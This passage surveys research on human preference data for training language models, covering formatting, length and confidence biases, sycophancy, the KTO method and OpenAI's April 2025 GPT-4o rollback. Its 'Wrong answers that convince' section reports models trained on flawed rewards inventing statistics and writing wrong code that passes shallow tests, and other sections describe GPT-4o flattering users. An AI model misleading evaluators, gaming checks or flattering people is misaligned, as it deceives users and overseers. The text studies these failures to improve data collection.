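3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

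The first two steps don't use people's choices, so a developer can run them before paying for any labels, to see which preferences the responses allow annotators to express. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. Yet the responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differ mainly in the content of the advice. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' different methods of sampling responses.

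As a check, the team predicted people's choices from the features alone, with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. In Community Alignment, 60% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, while 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct. The method can therefore detect that people prefer bullet points, but not that they miss mistakes. The features it finds correlate with people's choices but may not cause them, though a model can learn a correlate as easily as a cause.

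### The same feature in different datasets

The table shows how some of the features changed a response's win rate, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 |
| | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| | Going along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
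| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| | Refusing the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| | Informal language or slang | +7 |

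The Reddit data come from ordinary voting on comments that people wrote. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but scored higher. The rule allows for early comments having more time to collect votes.

Some preferences reverse from one dataset to the next. A flippant joke raises the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowers it in Anthropic's data. Reddit users reward a critical stance, and Community Alignment's annotators penalize it. When developers train on a mix of datasets, as many do, such preferences may cancel out or combine in unintended ways.

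When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the large penalty for sustainability, they found that the topic had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. A reward model trained on the data might still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who ask about it. Adding more prompts where the topic is relevant would help prevent this.

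On Arena, most of the refusals that lost to responses that complied were correct refusals of toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing scores 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error. The reversed labels reflect the developer's policy instead of what the voters wanted.

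### Length and formatting

Structured formatting is one of the few features that people reward in most of these datasets. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, with length held constant. Still, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs. Annotators varied more on this feature than on any other. Learning a separate weight for it from 16 of each annotator's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about one point of AUROC.

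A dataset's prompts and responses limit how much it can show about formatting preferences. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that the two responses in a pair differ in their use of bold or italic text in 60% of Arena pairs, 31% of MultiPref pairs and 2% of PRISM pairs. PRISM's responses were short and left little room for such formatting.

The evidence on length is more mixed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on upvotes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A language model trained against that reward model learned to write long answers of lower quality. However, Bansal and colleagues found no effect of length in their data. Verbosity was the most common source of the diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so people seem to disagree about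 length as often as they favor longer answers.

A developer can limit length when generating the responses, as PRISM did, or correct for it afterward. The correction adds the difference in word count, $\ell$, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)+\gamma \ell\big)$$

The developer then uses only $r$ to score responses. If $\gamma$ is 0.2 per 100 words, a response 300 words longer than an equally good one would win 65% of comparisons, and the correction removes that advantage from its score. The correction removes too much if the extra words usually contain something useful, because part of their value ends up in $\gamma$ and the reward model undervalues thorough answers.

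### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments on what a single quality score captures. In the first, one group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. In a regression, refusals lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered them much less.

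The researchers also included responses written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant. They also marked more of them as factually wrong, although the instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the response first and then found errors to support it.

The second experiment varied tone. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 responses. Separate groups rated quality, errors and tone, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. Crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without tone instructions, but the researchers found fewer.

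Overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). This doesn't establish that a confident tone raises the score, because better responses may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models of the same quality. They call this finding preliminary, and it is weak evidence about the effect of human feedback because Llama 2 differed from the other models in many other ways.

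The later results from Movva and colleagues suggest that people's preference for confidence depends on the subject. Reddit users favor definitive answers by 8 points, and annotators in Anthropic's data penalize uncertainty by 14. But PRISM's participants, who were often discussing abortion or religion, penalize definitive opinions by 8. A reward model trained on Anthropic's data may learn to penalize uncertainty even when nobody knows the answer.

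Asking annotators about factual errors in a separate question isn't enough, because tone biased the answers to that question in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators. The Skywork project's rule goes further: annotators had to look up factual claims, and a search result doesn't depend on how sure the response sounds.

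### Agreement with the user

In Sharma and colleagues' regression, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested preferences between truthful responses and ones that agree with a mistaken user, using 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user. A model wrote responses that agreed with the user, and a reward model picked the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred this response to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but still chose the agreeing response 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also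 mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These workers didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves, so their errors show how hard it is to spot a polished falsehood but are weak evidence of whether people like to hear that they are right. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret, because a bare correction is short and unhelpful as well as unwelcome.

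Training against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before that stage, and best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored made the responses it selected less sycophantic and required no new labels.

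Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the question with a stricter definition. Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human judges on 92% of 299 test items. They applied it to three datasets of human choices:

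| | Anthropic's comparisons | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (first row minus third) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

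In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people preferred it 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and on Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. The last two rows support this for Anthropic's data. They don't support it for Arena, where the gap is larger for the invalid moral claims than for the valid factual ones. (Some of these groups may be small. With 100 pairs, the minimum the team reported, a gap has a margin of error of about 15 points.)

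The datasets also differ in who judged and what they saw. Anthropic's workers imagined that they had written the request, Arena's voters judged responses to requests they had written, and Community Alignment's annotators chose among responses meant to represent diverse values. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. The researchers, who work at Meta, the company behind Community Alignment, recommend using representative annotators and more diverse responses, and checking how often users' claims in a dataset are valid. If nearly all the claims are valid, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons and the model may still learn to agree with everyone. Adding prompts like the one about the oak could help it learn to distinguish valid claims from invalid ones.

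### Wrong answers that convince

In the studies described so far, annotators judged existing responses. Wen and colleagues tested what happens after a model trains on such judgments. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a program.

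They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on careful human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the people in a pilot study, who had checked programs with two or three simple tests. They rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

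Thirty-five experienced readers then had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes for each program. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Errors in judgment, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
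|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. On the questions, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that supported its answer, whereas the original model had often argued for one option and ended up defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while a wrong program from the original model passed 58% but usually failed the first test a person tried.

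The judges put in as much effort after the training as before. They used their full 3 minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This makes the flawed reward a more likely cause than reinforcement learning itself.

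The study used small models from 2023, set tight time limits and let judges say only whether an output was correct. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but people also use them for work that is much harder to check. The programming result is the most useful to someone designing a protocol, because it shows a model exploiting a particular shortcut that people take. A developer could give annotators a broad set of ready-made tests, or the passages that support each claim, instead of more time to reread a persuasive argument. Wen and colleagues also suggest testing whether people are harder to fool when they give more detailed feedback, such as marks on particular sentences.

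### Feedback from people using the product

Developers don't have to recruit anyone to get feedback, because users supply it as they go.

| Source | Who answers | What they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Everyone who is assigned the item | Whatever the protocol allows |
| Thumbs | Users who feel moved to click | Up or down, for one response |
| Side-by-side choice in a product | Users who are shown two responses and don't skip the question | One response or the other |
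| Arena vote | Visitors who came to try out models | Either response, a tie, or both unsatisfactory |

Users know what they wanted, and their prompts are the ones the product has to handle. Arena also hides the models' names until the vote. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a release of 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 models and 126 detected languages. But users get no instructions or training, and nobody checks their work. Wen and colleagues note that such voters may spend only about a minute on a judgment.

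People who click may also differ from people who don't. Suppose a response pleases 8,000 of 10,000 users, and that 1% of the pleased users click thumbs-up while 8% of the displeased users click thumbs-down. The developer receives 80 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, a 33% approval rate for a response that 80% of users liked. If a more flattering version pleases the same number of users, but pleases them so much that 3% of them click, the developer receives 240 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down. The approval rate rises to 60%, although no more users are satisfied.

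*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) tries to correct for this by modeling how likely people are to give feedback. It treats silence as a missing label, since a silent user may have liked the response or hated it. The researchers simulated user behavior on existing datasets, so they knew the true preferences. A developer with real clicks would have to estimate why people stayed silent, which is much harder.

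### What a single thumb can train

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and a thumb belongs to only one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become since training began, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and let $z_0$ be an estimate of the average of $r$ over the model's own responses. The losses are

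$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{up}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{down}}\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big]$$

A thumbs-up raises a response's probability relative to the reference point, and a thumbs-down lowers it. Developers can use the weights $\lambda$ to compensate when one rating is much rarer than the other.

KTO responds weakly to labels that strongly contradict the model. With $\beta$ and the weights set to 1, the gradient has a size of 0.25 for a response at the reference point, but only 0.02 if a user gives a thumbs-down to a response that training has already pushed 4 units above it. In DPO, a label that contradicts the model by the same amount has a gradient of 0.98. An accidental click therefore affects KTO less, but KTO is also slower to correct the model when the label is right and the model is far off.

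In the 2024 experiments, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs. However, much of the training data came from splitting ordinary comparisons into a thumbs-up for the winner and a thumbs-down for the loser, so everyone's opinion was recorded. Thumbs from real users have the selection problem above, and they also depend on the difficulty of the prompt. In a comparison, both responses answer the same prompt, so its difficulty cancels out. A lone thumbs-down may mean that the response was poor or that the user asked for something impossible, and KTO in practice uses one reference point for a whole batch of prompts rather than one for each.

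### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what can happen when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are used in training. It describes an April update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained its updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

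OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a flattering response scores 0.5 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.4 higher on the thumbs signal. With equal weights, the honest response wins by 0.1. If the thumbs signal gets 1.5 times the weight of the primary signal, the flattering response wins by 0.1. Neither signal has changed, and both may be useful on most other prompts.

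The warning signs before release were weak. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the model because it gave the evaluation and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

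The trial had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Because the ratings were also part of the new reward, the trial was poorly suited to showing that the model was getting thumbs-ups in the wrong way.

How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the shift toward sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without each change, which would be needed to separate their effects.

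In a shorter statement a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually records how someone feels moments after reading. A user who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may click thumbs-up that evening and regret it by the summer, when there is no button to record the regret. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a release even when the trial results look good.

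### Judged preference and real votes

Votes on public websites are another way to check whether judges and users want the same things. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question, because a popular question brings more votes to all its answers. They also asked language models to write answers for four levels of popularity, and scored all the answers on logic, emotion and expression.

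When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers were more emotional and memorably expressed, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes. A formula fitted to the AI-written answers failed to rank real ones (correlation −0.07). When four language models judged the real answers directly, their rankings correlated with the votes at between −0.13 and 0.18. A developer using AI judges to predict upvotes would do little better than chance.

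Human judges also disagreed with the voters. One hundred annotators compared AI-written answers with ones written by people and said which they would like or endorse. They picked the AI's answer in 60% of 134 comparisons, though they nearly always thought the other sounded more human. The benchmark covered all four levels, so the human answers probably included some unpopular ones, and the annotators may have simply preferred a competent answer to a weak one. A better test of the gap would have had the same annotators choose between popular and unpopular human answers.

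Votes are an imperfect measure of preference. Zhang and colleagues' best predictor used all their scores for logic, emotion and expression, but its correlation with the votes on real answers was only 0.36. Much of the remaining variation in votes may come from factors annotators wouldn't see, such as how early an answer appeared or how many followers its writer had.
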